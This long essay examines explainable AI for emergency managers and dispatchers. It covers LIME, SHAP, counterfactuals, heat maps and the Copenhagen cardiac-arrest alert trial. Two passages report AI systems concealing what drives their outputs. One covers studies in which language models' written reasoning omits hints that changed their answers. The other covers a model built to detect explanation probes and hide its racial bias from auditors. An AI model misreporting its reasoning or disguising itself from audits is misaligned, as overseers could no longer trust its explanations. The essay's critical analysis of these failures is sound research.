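In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed research, mainly from philosophy and psychology, on how people explain things to each other. He found that people's explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks why a thing happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of something else, even if they don't mention the alternative. Explanations are also selective. People expect to hear one or two of the many causes that contributed, so a complete list of a model's 29,300 weights would not explain its decision to them.

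For the flood warning, the alternative depends on who is asking. If the system is advisory and the emergency manager has to approve the alert, the alternative is to wait an hour. A useful answer would be that the river may pass four metres by 6 a.m., that clearing the low streets takes two hours, that about one in three such forecasts comes true, and that the score would drop below the threshold if the upstream gauge read 30 centimetres lower. It would also include the broken rain gauge, which may be the most valuable item because the manager can phone someone who lives nearby and ask how hard it is raining.

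Miller also concluded that people find causes more satisfying than probabilities. I doubt this carries over well to emergency managers, who decide under uncertainty for a living and have to know how likely a flood is. They do need explanations to be short, because one that runs to several screens would add to the information they already have to filter. Situational awareness, or knowing what is going on, was the challenge named most often in Greenberg and Anderson's workshops, and one rural emergency manager described "constantly having to filter through a lot of white noise".

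A resident wants to know what to do, and why the warning applies to this street and not to the upper village. Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen reviewed decades of research on warnings in *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (1990) and found that people seldom act as soon as they receive one. They first try to find out whether the danger is real and whether it concerns them, often by asking other people. A good message therefore covers the hazard, the place, the time, what to do and who is sending it. It doesn't need to explain the model's reasoning. For example, "The river is expected to reach Mill Street by 5 a.m." gives residents there a reason to believe that the warning is for them.

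Suppose a woman on Weir Lane got no alert and was hurt when the water came in. She asks why Mill Street got a warning and her lane did not. Perhaps the lane lay fifty metres outside the area on the map. If so, the network did not cause the missed warning, and even a perfect explanation of the score of 0.34 would not answer her question. She needs to know who drew the boundary, when, and whether anyone had pointed out the mistake.

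She also has a reason to distrust a selective explanation. The manager and the resident have only minutes, so they need somebody to pick out the few facts that matter. She has months to go through the facts, and the people choosing them may be the ones she wants to sue. When Omnilert explained its false alarm in Baltimore County, it named only features of the scene and no features of its software. Those may have been the right causes, but the company had an interest in which causes it named.

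A single document could answer all these questions and would suit the woman on Weir Lane and her lawyer, but the other two couldn't use it at three in the morning.

### What emergency managers say

Shalini Misra of Virginia Tech surveyed US emergency managers about their attitudes to AI and whether they would rely on it in various crisis decisions. Her essay on the findings, in Reia, Forelle and Wang's collection *Reimagining AI for Environmental Justice and Creativity* (2025), doesn't give the number of people surveyed. She writes that if managers are to rely on AI, sometimes against their own experience, they need to know what factors the system used and be able to trace a decision through a process that meets their own standards.

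Misra reports that the managers were less inclined to rely on AI, though not because of wariness or a lack of trust. But a few lines later she writes that there is "little trust in AI without transparency". The two statements may be compatible. A manager can believe a forecast and still hesitate to act on it, knowing that the county council will want a justification afterwards and won't accept "the computer gave it 0.34". On this reading, managers want reasons partly so that they can answer for the decision, and a more accurate model would not remove that need.

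*Towards XAI for Information Extraction on Online Media Data* (Dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson, 2023) describes a working group of 35 experts and practitioners who had taken part in AI projects on disaster risk, a field that includes long-term work such as flood mapping. The practitioners thought it important for a model's predictions to come with a justification. The paper also reviews research in which specialists felt less ownership of black-box models because they could not easily build their own judgement into them. They could only check the output or improve the training data. It is hard for specialists to defend a model in public if they could not apply their own expertise to how it works.

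Virginia Tech also worked with 30 emergency managers from the Washington, D.C., area, who attended a workshop in August 2024. Some had used AI for planning but not during an actual emergency, according to Virginia Tech's *Can AI tools help in an emergency?* (2024). This makes sense if explanations are poor, because a planner has weeks to check a draft against other sources. Similarly, some managers in Misra's survey were comfortable with AI helping to write preparedness advice but not with it sending messages automatically, especially during an emergency.

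*To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (Islam, 2025), another Virginia Tech study, draws on workshops with American emergency managers and reports that most remained cautious, citing bias, transparency and the "black box". This may not be independent confirmation, because the university had planned further workshops in 2025 with the same 30 people, so Islam may be describing many of the same views.

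Greenberg and Anderson's evidence is newer and broader. Between December 2025 and March 2026, Aspen Digital held workshops and interviews with 49 participants from 37 organisations, including governments, non-profits and universities. Many doubted the accuracy of current models. Some worried that they would fall behind the private sector and the public in using AI, and be unable to "understand, coordinate, or challenge actions based on AI". This worry is about AI that others use, rather than an opaque system in one's own office. If an electricity company's software cuts power to part of a town during a fire, the emergency manager has to ask the company for reasons, much like the resident in the flood.

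The participants also saw the most promise in predictive analytics for decision support, a category that includes the flood model. The initiative behind the workshops promotes responsible use of AI, so it probably attracted people who were fairly favorable to the technology. This makes their doubts more convincing and their enthusiasm slightly less convincing.

Barr and colleagues report that participants in PNNL's exercises suggested treating AI as an intern and reviewing all its work before making a decision. This is good advice for a draft evacuation plan, which an experienced planner can read and correct. It's much less clear how to review a score of 0.34, which has no text to read or argument to check. The reviewer would have to make a separate forecast from the gauge readings, and an agency with one employee can't do that at night.

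PNNL's evidence also has limits. *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research* (Betzsold, Otte and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report from the same programme, describes three exercises held that spring in Nashua, Boulder and Seattle. PNNL recruited participants through its own contacts and from people who had shown interest in its previous activities. The participants devised new technology for mitigation, the slow work of reducing risks before a disaster, so the exercises are not direct evidence of what they would want to know about an alert during one.

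Explanation may also get more attention in research about trust than in managers' daily work. Foubert, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Role of AI in Emergency Management*, interviewed 32 US emergency managers about how they use technology and what they would like from it, and identified 136 possible uses of AI. The abstract mentions staff shortages, falling funds and expensive products with narrow uses, but not explanation. An abstract is weak evidence, but managers who are short of staff and money might well put those problems first.

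All of these studies used small groups, except Misra's survey, whose size the essay doesn't give. They help identify what worries people but are poor evidence of how common those worries are. Some of the percentages that seem to fill this gap are also weak evidence. Barr and colleagues report that 79% of emergency management organisations say their frontline teams lack training in digital tools, and that 82% cite growing training needs. Both figures come from a survey by Samsara, which sells technology for managing vehicle fleets, as reported in the trade magazine *Government Fleet*. The PNNL report describes the respondents as emergency management professionals "across 21 industries in 7 countries", which suggests that many of them work for ordinary businesses. It gives neither the number of respondents nor the wording of the questions. The figures could be roughly right, but I wouldn't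 use them to describe county emergency managers.

### Could a good track record replace reasons?

Some people think it is a mistake to demand reasons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that where our understanding of causes is incomplete, careful testing of accuracy can matter more than an explanation. Doctors were right to prescribe aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had good evidence that it was effective. Similarly, an emergency manager who knows that a flood model has performed well for years might reasonably act on it without knowing anything about its weights. Dela Cruz and colleagues cite earlier arguments that requiring every system to explain every decision would make systems slower and more expensive, and that the need for explanation depends on how opaque the model is and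 how serious its errors are.

Weather forecasters are a good test of this view because they can compare a forecast with the next day's weather. Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, interviewed 16 forecasters at the US National Weather Service about prototype AI products for severe hail and types of storm. They asked how the modelling technique, training, inputs, performance and the chance to interact with the output affected the forecasters' trust. The forecasters gradually decided whether to trust a product, rather than deciding when they first saw it. In a related study, Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2024), in *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML*, interviewed 29 forecasters between October 2021 and July 2023 and found them tentatively open to AI.

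This fits London's argument fairly well, since a forecaster who uses a product for a season learns where it fails. But neither study compared a well-tested black box with a less accurate model that forecasters could understand, so they don't establish that performance matters more than understanding the model. Forecasters also have meteorological training and other models to compare, while an emergency manager with a single flood score may have neither.

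A bigger difficulty is that the track record often doesn't exist. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, a RAND report by Jensen, Riposo and colleagues (2026), describes a crowded market in which emergency managers have little standardised information about how AI products perform in their kind of work. For rare events, even an honest vendor may have little evidence to offer. If the valley has flooded twice in 20 years and the model would have caught both floods, its measured sensitivity is 100%. But a model that catches only half of all floods would have a one in four chance of catching both. Records from other valleys would help only to the extent that the model performs similarly in this one.

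Call triage is more promising because a busy centre handles enough calls to build a useful record within months. But the centre would have to find out what happened to the callers, and Seattle's fire department does not track those it transfers to the nurse line.

A track record describes how the model does across many nights, but reasons can also help people judge a single forecast. A duty officer who learns that the rain gauge is broken has grounds to doubt that night's forecast, even if the model is excellent. For the woman on Weir Lane, a sensitivity of 95% would mean only that the system misses one flood in twenty, and she would still want to know who drew the map.

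## Which methods produce explanations, and how far can they be trusted?

The county could give a duty officer reasons for a score of 0.34 by replacing its flood network with an interpretable model, or by keeping the network and adding post hoc explanations. Many post hoc methods work on any model, even one whose vendor keeps its workings secret, because they only change the inputs and record the output. But their explanations may not be faithful to the model, and the duty officer can't easily tell whether they are.

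### Interpretable models

The European Commission's Combined Drought Indicator needs no separate explanation. Human experts wrote its rules, and it uses no statistical learning, according to Fioravanti, Essenfelder Hrast and Toreti's *Empowering Disaster Risk Management with eXplainable AI* (2025). It issues a "watch" when rainfall is well below normal, a "warning" when the soil has dried out too, and an "alert" when the vegetation also shows stress.

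Software can also learn rules from data. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the list of if-then rules with the lowest value of

share of past cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when that lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. It used records from Broward County, Florida, to learn three rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. They predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. The rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use, which takes in more than 130 factors.

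A judge can see what a list like this leaves out, such as the seriousness of the current charge, and allow for it. COMPAS does not use the current charge either, but Rudin thinks many judges may not know that.

A faithful rule can still produce bad decisions. If a soil sensor failed, the drought rules would give a clear reason for a false alarm. A rule list also stops being interpretable when it grows to 200 conditions, and it needs inputs that mean something individually, such as age or rainfall, unlike a single pixel of a camera picture.

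### Local surrogates: LIME

A complicated model may behave quite simply within a small range of conditions. LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, relies on this. It fits a simple model, called a local surrogate, around a single case. For the flood warning it would work like this:

1. The software makes thousands of altered copies of the night's readings by adding random noise.
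2. It runs the flood network on every copy and records the scores.
3. It gives more weight to the copies that are closest to the real readings.
4. It finds the weighted sum of a few readings that best reproduces the scores.

In the notation of Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, slightly simplified, the surrogate g is the one that minimises

Σ π(x′) [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

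Here x′ is an altered copy, f(x′) is the network's score for it, g(x′) is the surrogate's score, π(x′) is the weight for closeness, and Ω(g) is a penalty for using many readings. The duty officer might learn that, on a night like this one, every extra 10 millimetres of rain adds 0.04 to the score.

A surrogate's explanation depends on how widely the altered copies of a case vary. Suppose a network's score stays at 0.10 until the day's rainfall reaches 60 millimetres, then jumps to 0.70, and tonight's total is 70. If the copies range from 65 to 75 millimetres, they all score 0.70, so the surrogate gives rainfall no effect. If they range from 40 to 100, it gives rainfall a large effect. Both surrogates fit their copies as well as a straight line can, but neither includes the useful fact that the score jumps at 60 millimetres.

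Random noise also creates impossible nights, such as one with a river in flood after a dry month. The network learned nothing about such nights in training, so its scores for them may be close to arbitrary, but those scores still affect the explanation.

### Shapley values: SHAP

The most popular convention for dividing the credit for a joint effect comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings among its members, and in 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee applied the idea to models under the name SHAP. The Shapley value of an input is the amount it adds to the score, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be added:

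φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

In this formula, n is the number of inputs, S is any set of inputs that leaves out input i, |S| is the size of that set, and v(S) is the score when the model has only the inputs in S. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. The second bracket is the change in score when i is added to S.

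For example, a flood model with two inputs, rainfall and river level, might score 0.10 with neither, 0.40 with rainfall alone, 0.30 with river level alone and 0.90 with both. The inputs can be added in only two orders, so each order counts for half.

| Order | Rainfall adds | River level adds |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall first | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 |
| River level first | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 |
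| Average | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The two Shapley values add up to 0.80, the full rise in the score from 0.10 to 0.90. Separately, the inputs add 0.30 and 0.20. The remaining 0.30 comes from the two inputs acting together, and Shapley's rule gives half of it to each. An operator gets a complete and tidy account of the score.

The 0.45 doesn't measure how much of the danger the rain caused. Without the rain, the model would have scored 0.30 if the river had been just as high anyway, a drop of 0.60. More likely, the river would have been at its usual level too, because rain fills rivers, and the score would have been 0.10, a drop of 0.80. The values also don't show what would make the valley safer. A technician could lower the score by lifting the river gauge out of the water, but that wouldn't stop the river from rising.

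Most models can't run with an input missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from a set of background cases. The starting score of 0.10 is the average for those cases, and an engineer who chose only winter nights as the background would get different shares. The number of combinations of inputs doubles with each added input. For the 192 readings in the county's network, it would be about 6 × 10⁵⁷, so the software has to estimate the shares from a sample of combinations.

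### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. If the county sends a warning at a score of 0.50, the two-input model's output has two such explanations. The score would have been 0.30 with typical rainfall and 0.40 with a typical river level, so the county would not have sent a warning in either case. Anyone who can run the model can check these statements, which is an advantage over a surrogate.

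It is hard to choose which counterfactual to report. Software usually picks the smallest change, but its designers' method of comparison determines whether 10 millimetres less rain counts as a smaller change than a river 20 centimetres lower. Rudin objects that the smallest change also differs from person to person. In her example, a loan applicant would have qualified with $1,000 less debt, which one applicant could arrange easily and another could not. In an emergency, the person affected often can't change anything. A caller gains little from learning that a calmer voice would have got a higher priority, although a regulator would want to know.

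Some software explains a decision by showing what would have happened otherwise. Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, built a program that schedules hospital nurses under written rules, with a penalty for breaking each one. Splitting up a nurse's days off adds three penalty points. Understaffing a shift adds five points plus the number of missing nurses, so one nurse on a night shift that needs three adds seven. When a user asks about an assignment, the program reports the bad result that the assignment avoided. The explanation uses the same rules and penalties that produced the schedule, which is possible only because somebody wrote them down. A dispatch centre could explain its rosters in the same way.

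### Heat maps for images

A heat map colours the parts of a picture that most affected the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Other kinds average many such measurements, or add them up as the picture changes from blank to complete.

A heat map for the alert at Kenwood High School might have shown whether the weapon detector reacted to Taki Allen's crisp packet or to something behind him. It wouldn't have shown what about the packet resembled a gun. Rudin illustrates this with a photograph of a dog, where the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Researchers often publish only the map for the correct label, so readers don't notice the similarity.

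Heat maps are more useful for catching a model that relies on the wrong part of a picture. Rudin mentions a network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which described the type of machine, not the patient's body. She argues that even an ordinary explanation method would have exposed this. But some methods of making heat maps fail a basic test. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned weights of image networks with random numbers. Some of the methods they tested still produced much the same maps, so those maps can't have depended much on what the networks had learned.

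### Reasoning that language models write out

A language model can write out steps before it answers, and this chain of thought is the easiest explanation for a dispatcher to read. It is faithful if the steps led to the answer, but a model can also reach the answer directly from the prompt and produce plausible steps alongside it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) requires that faithful steps be enough to determine the answer and that the model actually use them.

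Researchers test whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by adding a known influence to the prompt and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions, first plain and then with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases a model switched to the answer in a written hint, so the hint had evidently influenced it. Another language model judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates from 39.7% to 89.9% across models.

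Models acknowledged a hint 79.4% of the time when it was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% when it was presented as a professor's opinion, and 35.5% when it was presented as the model's own earlier answer. The last two kinds of hint are more worrying for a dispatch centre, because a call record may well contain a colleague's guess or the priority from an earlier call. A model that copied either one could still attribute its decision to the patient's breathing.

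These percentages depend heavily on the test. A second way of judging the same cases, which searched for keywords before asking other models, gave 82.6% instead of 69.7%. For DeepSeek-R1, Chen and colleagues got 39% in 2025, while Young got 74.8%. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser definition of acknowledgement. Models released since then may also differ. Across all these versions, written reasoning often leaves out something that changed the answer.

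By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young's suggestion that the models suppress the information seems too strong, since the prompt asked only for one of four options and a short answer didn't have to mention the hint. Still, a dispatcher who sees only the final answer would miss most of these acknowledgements.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises research suggesting that written reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right, and that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A strong model could probably produce a simple triage label at once, so if these findings hold, its reasons for the label deserve less trust than the steps of a long calculation. An agency could check the reasoning by changing the factor given as decisive,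 running the case again and seeing whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. *Position* (2026) describes this test and proposes training models to pass it.

### Methods that disagree, and models that hide bias

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, ran six explanation methods on the same predictions. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, they compared the 11 words each method ranked as most important. Most pairs of methods gave fewer than 10% of these words the same rank. For images, LIME and SHAP agreed well when both treated patches of the image as inputs, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two gradient methods that worked pixel by pixel had a correlation of 0.001, or practically none.

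Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they measure different things. In the two-input flood model, deleting one input at a time gives rainfall 0.60 and river level 0.50, while SHAP gives them 0.45 and 0.35. All four numbers are correct, but a duty officer who sees a bar chart labelled "reasons for this warning" can't tell which method produced it.

Specialists don't have a good way to choose either. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into such disagreements. In 86% of responses to a separate survey, participants described an arbitrary rule, such as going with a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree about them. This would make the charts more consistent, but methods that agree can still both be unfaithful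 to the model.

A dishonest vendor could also exploit these methods. LIME and SHAP test a model on altered cases, and Slack and colleagues found that software can learn to tell these from real ones. They built a model that used only race or sex to decide cases that looked real, and a harmless feature to decide cases that looked altered. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly detected emissions tests and cut their emissions during them.

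On two crime data sets, the trick made LIME rank the harmless feature as the most important in every test case, while the disguised model made exactly the same decisions as the openly biased one. SHAP was harder to fool. With one harmless feature, the disguise moved race or sex out of first place in 84% to 100% of cases, but with two it succeeded in only about 70%. The disguised models also made different decisions from the biased originals in 9% to 25% of cases, so hiding the bias from SHAP meant giving up some of it. Later work, such as *SHLIME* (2025), tries to defend both methods. An agency that can inspect the vendor's code would have a better chance of finding the switch than one that can only send in test cases.

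Explanations can also suggest a bias that isn't there. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple surrogate model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so a surrogate can use race to imitate a score that doesn't depend on it. COMPAS may or may not depend on race in some other way, but its formula is secret and the surrogate couldn't be used to tell.

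### Explained models of wildfire and rain

In *From Black Box to Insight*, Vu, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied SHAP to wildfire prediction. Their main data set covers the Mediterranean and has 25,722 samples, each covering 24 features, such as temperature, humidity and distance from roads, over 30 days. A smaller data set covers California and has 1,248 samples of 11 days each. They trained five models on each data set. On the Mediterranean data, the three neural networks were right 86% to 88% of the time, while the two models that each combine 100 decision trees were right 77% and 75% of the time.

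Temperature contributed most to the predictions in all the models, and recent days generally mattered more than earlier ones. In the Mediterranean, humidity was also important. These findings fit what fire scientists already know. The team then retrained one network on the ten features that SHAP had ranked highest, and its accuracy was 83.9%, compared with 80.1% for the ten lowest and 87.2% for all 24. The ranking evidently reflects real differences in how useful the features are, although the small gap between the top and bottom ten suggests that they carry much of the same information.

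On average, soil moisture made one network less likely to predict a fire and another more likely to, yet the two were almost equally accurate, at 87.0% and 87.5%. Each explanation may be faithful to its own network, but a fire chief who wanted to know how soil moisture affects fires would get an answer that depended on which network the agency had bought.

The team also explained only fires that the models had predicted correctly. Explanations of false alarms and missed fires may be quite different, and would probably be more useful to a duty officer. About a third of the satellite readings of ground temperature were missing, so the team filled them in with averages. SHAP ranked ground temperature among the most important features, so a particular fire could be attributed to a temperature that was never measured.

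Vu and colleagues recommend the explanations to emergency planners but don't report testing them with any planners. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) showed theirs to users in *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model*. Their model takes seven radar images, ten minutes apart, and predicts no rain, light rain or heavy rain over Korea for the next six hours. The researchers produced three kinds of explanation: the model's past performance in similar weather, a heat map of the radar image, and a confidence level for each point on the map.

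The team compared heat map methods by deleting the areas that each one marked as most important and measuring how quickly the forecasts got worse. They chose the method that was most faithful by this test. Even so, when experts looked at a monsoon front, its map mostly highlighted the edge of the radar's range, probably because the rain was arriving from beyond that range. The team regarded this as an artefact.

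Four forecasters at Korea's weather agency then tried the system. They found the heat maps hard to understand, and thought they were unlikely to use either the heat maps or the confidence levels in practice because they have to decide quickly. Past performance and confidence levels did increase their trust somewhat. Four people is a very small sample, but a survey of 16 American forecasters by Cains and colleagues points the same way. At least half considered it essential to know how a model fails, how its forecasts compare with what happened, and what its inputs are. The survey also asked about heat maps and rankings of important inputs, but the paper does not list either among the items that at least half considered essential.

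These users were all weather forecasters, and no emergency managers tested the explanations in these studies. Evidence about residents is also limited. *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints* (2026), a study of a proposed wildfire risk tool for Los Angeles County, found little research on how to present such risks to residents.

### Should agencies use only interpretable models?

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks agencies should stop trying to explain black boxes when the stakes are high. She argues that an explanation can't match the model everywhere, because then nobody would need the original model. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which those are. This is a strong objection to surrogates, but a weaker one to counterfactuals, which can be exactly true, and to exact Shapley values, where the main danger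 is that people misread them.

Rudin's second argument is that complicated models hide ordinary mistakes. If a clerk has a 1% chance of mistyping each of COMPAS's 130 factors, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. She also describes the California wildfires of 2018, when Google showed air quality predictions from BreezoMeter, a company with a secret machine learning model. The model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while people were finding ash on their cars, and outsiders could not find out why.

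The usual argument for black-box models is that they are more accurate. Krishna and colleagues say this is often true of deep neural networks, which they say explains the interest in post hoc explanations. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for data with meaningful features, like age or rainfall. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and she gained far more by using interpretable models to find errors in the data.

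The wildfire study by Vu and colleagues can't show what an agency would lose by choosing an interpretable model. It compared neural networks with combinations of 100 trees, which nobody could follow by hand, and not with a short rule list or scoring system. The results seem to favour the networks, which led by about ten points in the Mediterranean, but in California the best network led the better of the two tree models by only 2.4 points.

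Rudin's proposed rule is also milder than the title of her paper. She suggests banning a black box from certain high-stakes decisions only where an interpretable model performs equally well. The rule would allow a black box that catches more cardiac arrests than an interpretable model does. But someone would have to build the interpretable model to make the comparison, which takes skill and money that few emergency agencies have. Under her weaker proposal, organisations that introduce black boxes would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This would give the work to the organisations best placed to do it, though they would have little reason to build a strong interpretable model.

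Images are a harder case, as Rudin acknowledges. Deep learning has brought large gains there, and it's less clear what an interpretable model would look like. One option is a network that compares parts of a new image with parts of known examples. A weapon detector built this way would show the gun that an object supposedly resembles. However, Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that such a network can treat two patches as similar when people see no resemblance. Another option is a network that first identifies features people have names for, then decides from those alone. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues tried this on knee X-rays and bird photographs in 2020 and found its accuracy competitive with ordinary networks.

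Emergency calls raise the same problem with sound. A traditional phone line carries 8,000 measurements a second, and none of them means anything by itself, so no call-taker could apply a rule to them directly. A black-box model could turn the call into a short list of facts, such as "not breathing normally" or "over 65", and a scoring rule could turn the list into a priority. The system would lose anything in the caller's tone or pace that the list didn't cover, and the step from sound to facts would remain opaque. But the call-taker has heard the same call and can correct a wrong fact before the rule uses it.

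## Do explanations and human checks lead to better decisions?

An explanation helps an operator if it leads them to follow good advice more often and bad advice less often. Researchers can test this by giving some operators a system's advice, with or without reasons, and comparing their decisions with those of operators who work alone. The fullest evidence from emergency dispatch comes from Copenhagen, where software analyses calls for signs of cardiac arrest. The software detects more arrests than the dispatchers do, but in a randomised trial its alerts made no clear difference to how many the dispatchers recognised. The alerts came without reasons, and some researchers think this partly explains the result.

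### From call audio to alert

In a cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping and the patient loses consciousness, so someone else has to call for help. The chance of survival falls by about 10% a minute until someone starts cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). A dispatcher who recognises the arrest can talk the caller through chest compressions while the ambulance is coming. But arrests make up only about 1% of calls, and each of Copenhagen's 65 or so dispatchers handles 10 to 20 a year. They have failed to recognise about a quarter of them.

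The software comes from Corti, the company that also supplies Seattle's fire department. Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues (2021), in *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, describe how a call becomes an alert:

1. A neural network converts the words of the caller and the dispatcher into Danish text.
2. A classifier takes the text and calculates the probability of a cardiac arrest.
3. If the probability passes a fixed threshold, an alert appears on the dispatcher's screen.
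4. The dispatcher decides what to do about it.

For example, the probability rises if the caller confirms that the patient is unconscious. It rises again if the caller mentions blue lips, and the two together set off the alert. The text includes the dispatcher's questions, so a dispatcher who already suspects an arrest can raise the probability by asking about it.

An earlier version also used background sounds. Many patients gasp for a while after their heart stops, and this sound is a strong sign of an arrest. Passing buses and chairs scraping across a floor sound similar, and the false alarms led the designers to restrict the model to words. Much of what the model does with those words is harder to explain than this decision. When callers spoke English, the first network tried to turn their speech into Danish. The system often classified these calls correctly anyway, and nobody could say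 why it succeeded with some and failed with others. Zicari's team assessed the system under a procedure called Z-Inspection, but they also had to treat it as a black box because Corti kept the details secret.

### Results on recorded calls

*Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest* (Blomberg, Folke and colleagues, 2019) tested the model on recordings of 108,607 calls from 2014, of which 918 were arrests that met the study's criteria. The model recognised 84.1% of the arrests, while dispatchers had recognised 72.5% at the time. When both recognised an arrest, the model was usually about ten seconds faster, and occasionally minutes faster. It also raised more false alarms, with a specificity of 97.3% against the dispatchers' 98.8%. The comparison slightly favours the model, because its results came at the end of each recording and a dispatcher needs to know much sooner.

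The model flagged 117 cardiac arrests that the dispatchers missed, while the dispatchers recognised only 10 that the model missed. A team that used the better judgement on every call would have found 782 of the 918 arrests, or 85.2%, compared with 84.1% for the model alone. The dispatchers could therefore add almost nothing to the number of arrests found, and their main contribution would have to be rejecting false alarms.

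### The randomised trial

In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) then tested the same model on live calls from September 2018 to December 2019. The model recalculated the probability of cardiac arrest every second. When a call crossed the threshold, the software chose at random whether to show the dispatcher the alert or only record it. The dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, had an hour's introduction to the system and a month to get used to it before the trial.

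The software randomised 5,242 calls. Most turned out not to be cardiac arrests, and the researchers excluded these and some others, such as repeat calls about the same patient and calls where someone had already started CPR. That left 654 cardiac arrests.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests analysed | 318 | 336 |
| Recognised by the dispatcher | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| CPR instructions started | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
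| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |

The difference in recognition was not statistically significant (P = 0.15), but this doesn't show that the alerts were useless. A standard calculation from the published counts gives a 95% confidence interval from about 1.6 percentage points worse with alerts to 6.8 points better. The team had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, but dispatchers without alerts recognised 90.5% of the arrests, so alerts could have improved recognition by at most 9.5 points.

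The timing is stronger evidence that the alerts changed little. Dispatchers recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after an alert appeared, compared with 22 seconds after it would have appeared when the software hid it. Recognition also seems not to have been the biggest obstacle to CPR, because dispatchers recognised more than 90% of these arrests but started CPR instructions in fewer than two thirds. An alert doesn't help a dispatcher who has already recognised the arrest but can't get the caller to begin CPR.

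Some later summaries make the trial sound more successful than it was. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a review of the field by Puticiu, Pop and colleagues (2025), says that the trial "further validated" real-time support, and gives the 93.1% and 90.5% without mentioning that the difference could easily be due to chance. Copenhagen put the system into regular use in autumn 2020, before the trial paper appeared in January 2021.

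### Why most alerts were false

Suppose a model with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 97% analyses 10,000 calls, 100 of them about cardiac arrests. It raises 85 true alerts and 297 false ones, so only about 22% of its alerts are correct. These round numbers are illustrative but close to the published ones.

| | Illustration | 2014 recordings | Live calls, 2018–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that were arrests | 1% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
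| Sensitivity | 85% | 84.1% | 85.0% |
| Specificity | 97% | 97.3% | 97.4% |
| Alerts that were right | 22% | 21% | 18% |

The model's performance was unusually consistent, almost identical on live calls and recordings. The share of alerts that were correct still fell, mainly because cardiac arrests were slightly rarer among the live calls. In the illustration, Corti would have to cut the false alarm rate from 3% to under 0.9% for half of the alerts to be correct. If 5% of calls were cardiac arrests, 60% of alerts would be correct even with the original 3% false alarm rate.

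Although 18% of the alerts were correct, fewer were useful, because most of the correct ones concerned arrests that the dispatcher would have recognised anyway. Dispatchers saw 2,581 alerts over the 16-month trial, or about 40 each, of which about seven were correct. Judging by the calls where alerts were hidden, dispatchers working alone would have missed only about 30 of the 318 arrests in the calls where alerts were shown. So roughly one alert in 85 concerned an arrest that the dispatcher would otherwise have missed, and many dispatchers probably never saw such an alert.

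Zicari and colleagues found no organised way for ambulance crews to tell dispatchers what they had found at the scene. Dispatchers could see many alerts that looked wrong during calls, but might not hear when one turned out to be right.

The trial's figures also give a rough idea of how often the model was right when it and the dispatcher disagreed. Across both groups, dispatchers missed 54 arrests that the model had flagged. There were also 1,519 false alarms in which the dispatcher had sent less than the full cardiac arrest response. If these are the disagreements, the model was right in about 3% of them and the dispatcher was right in the rest.

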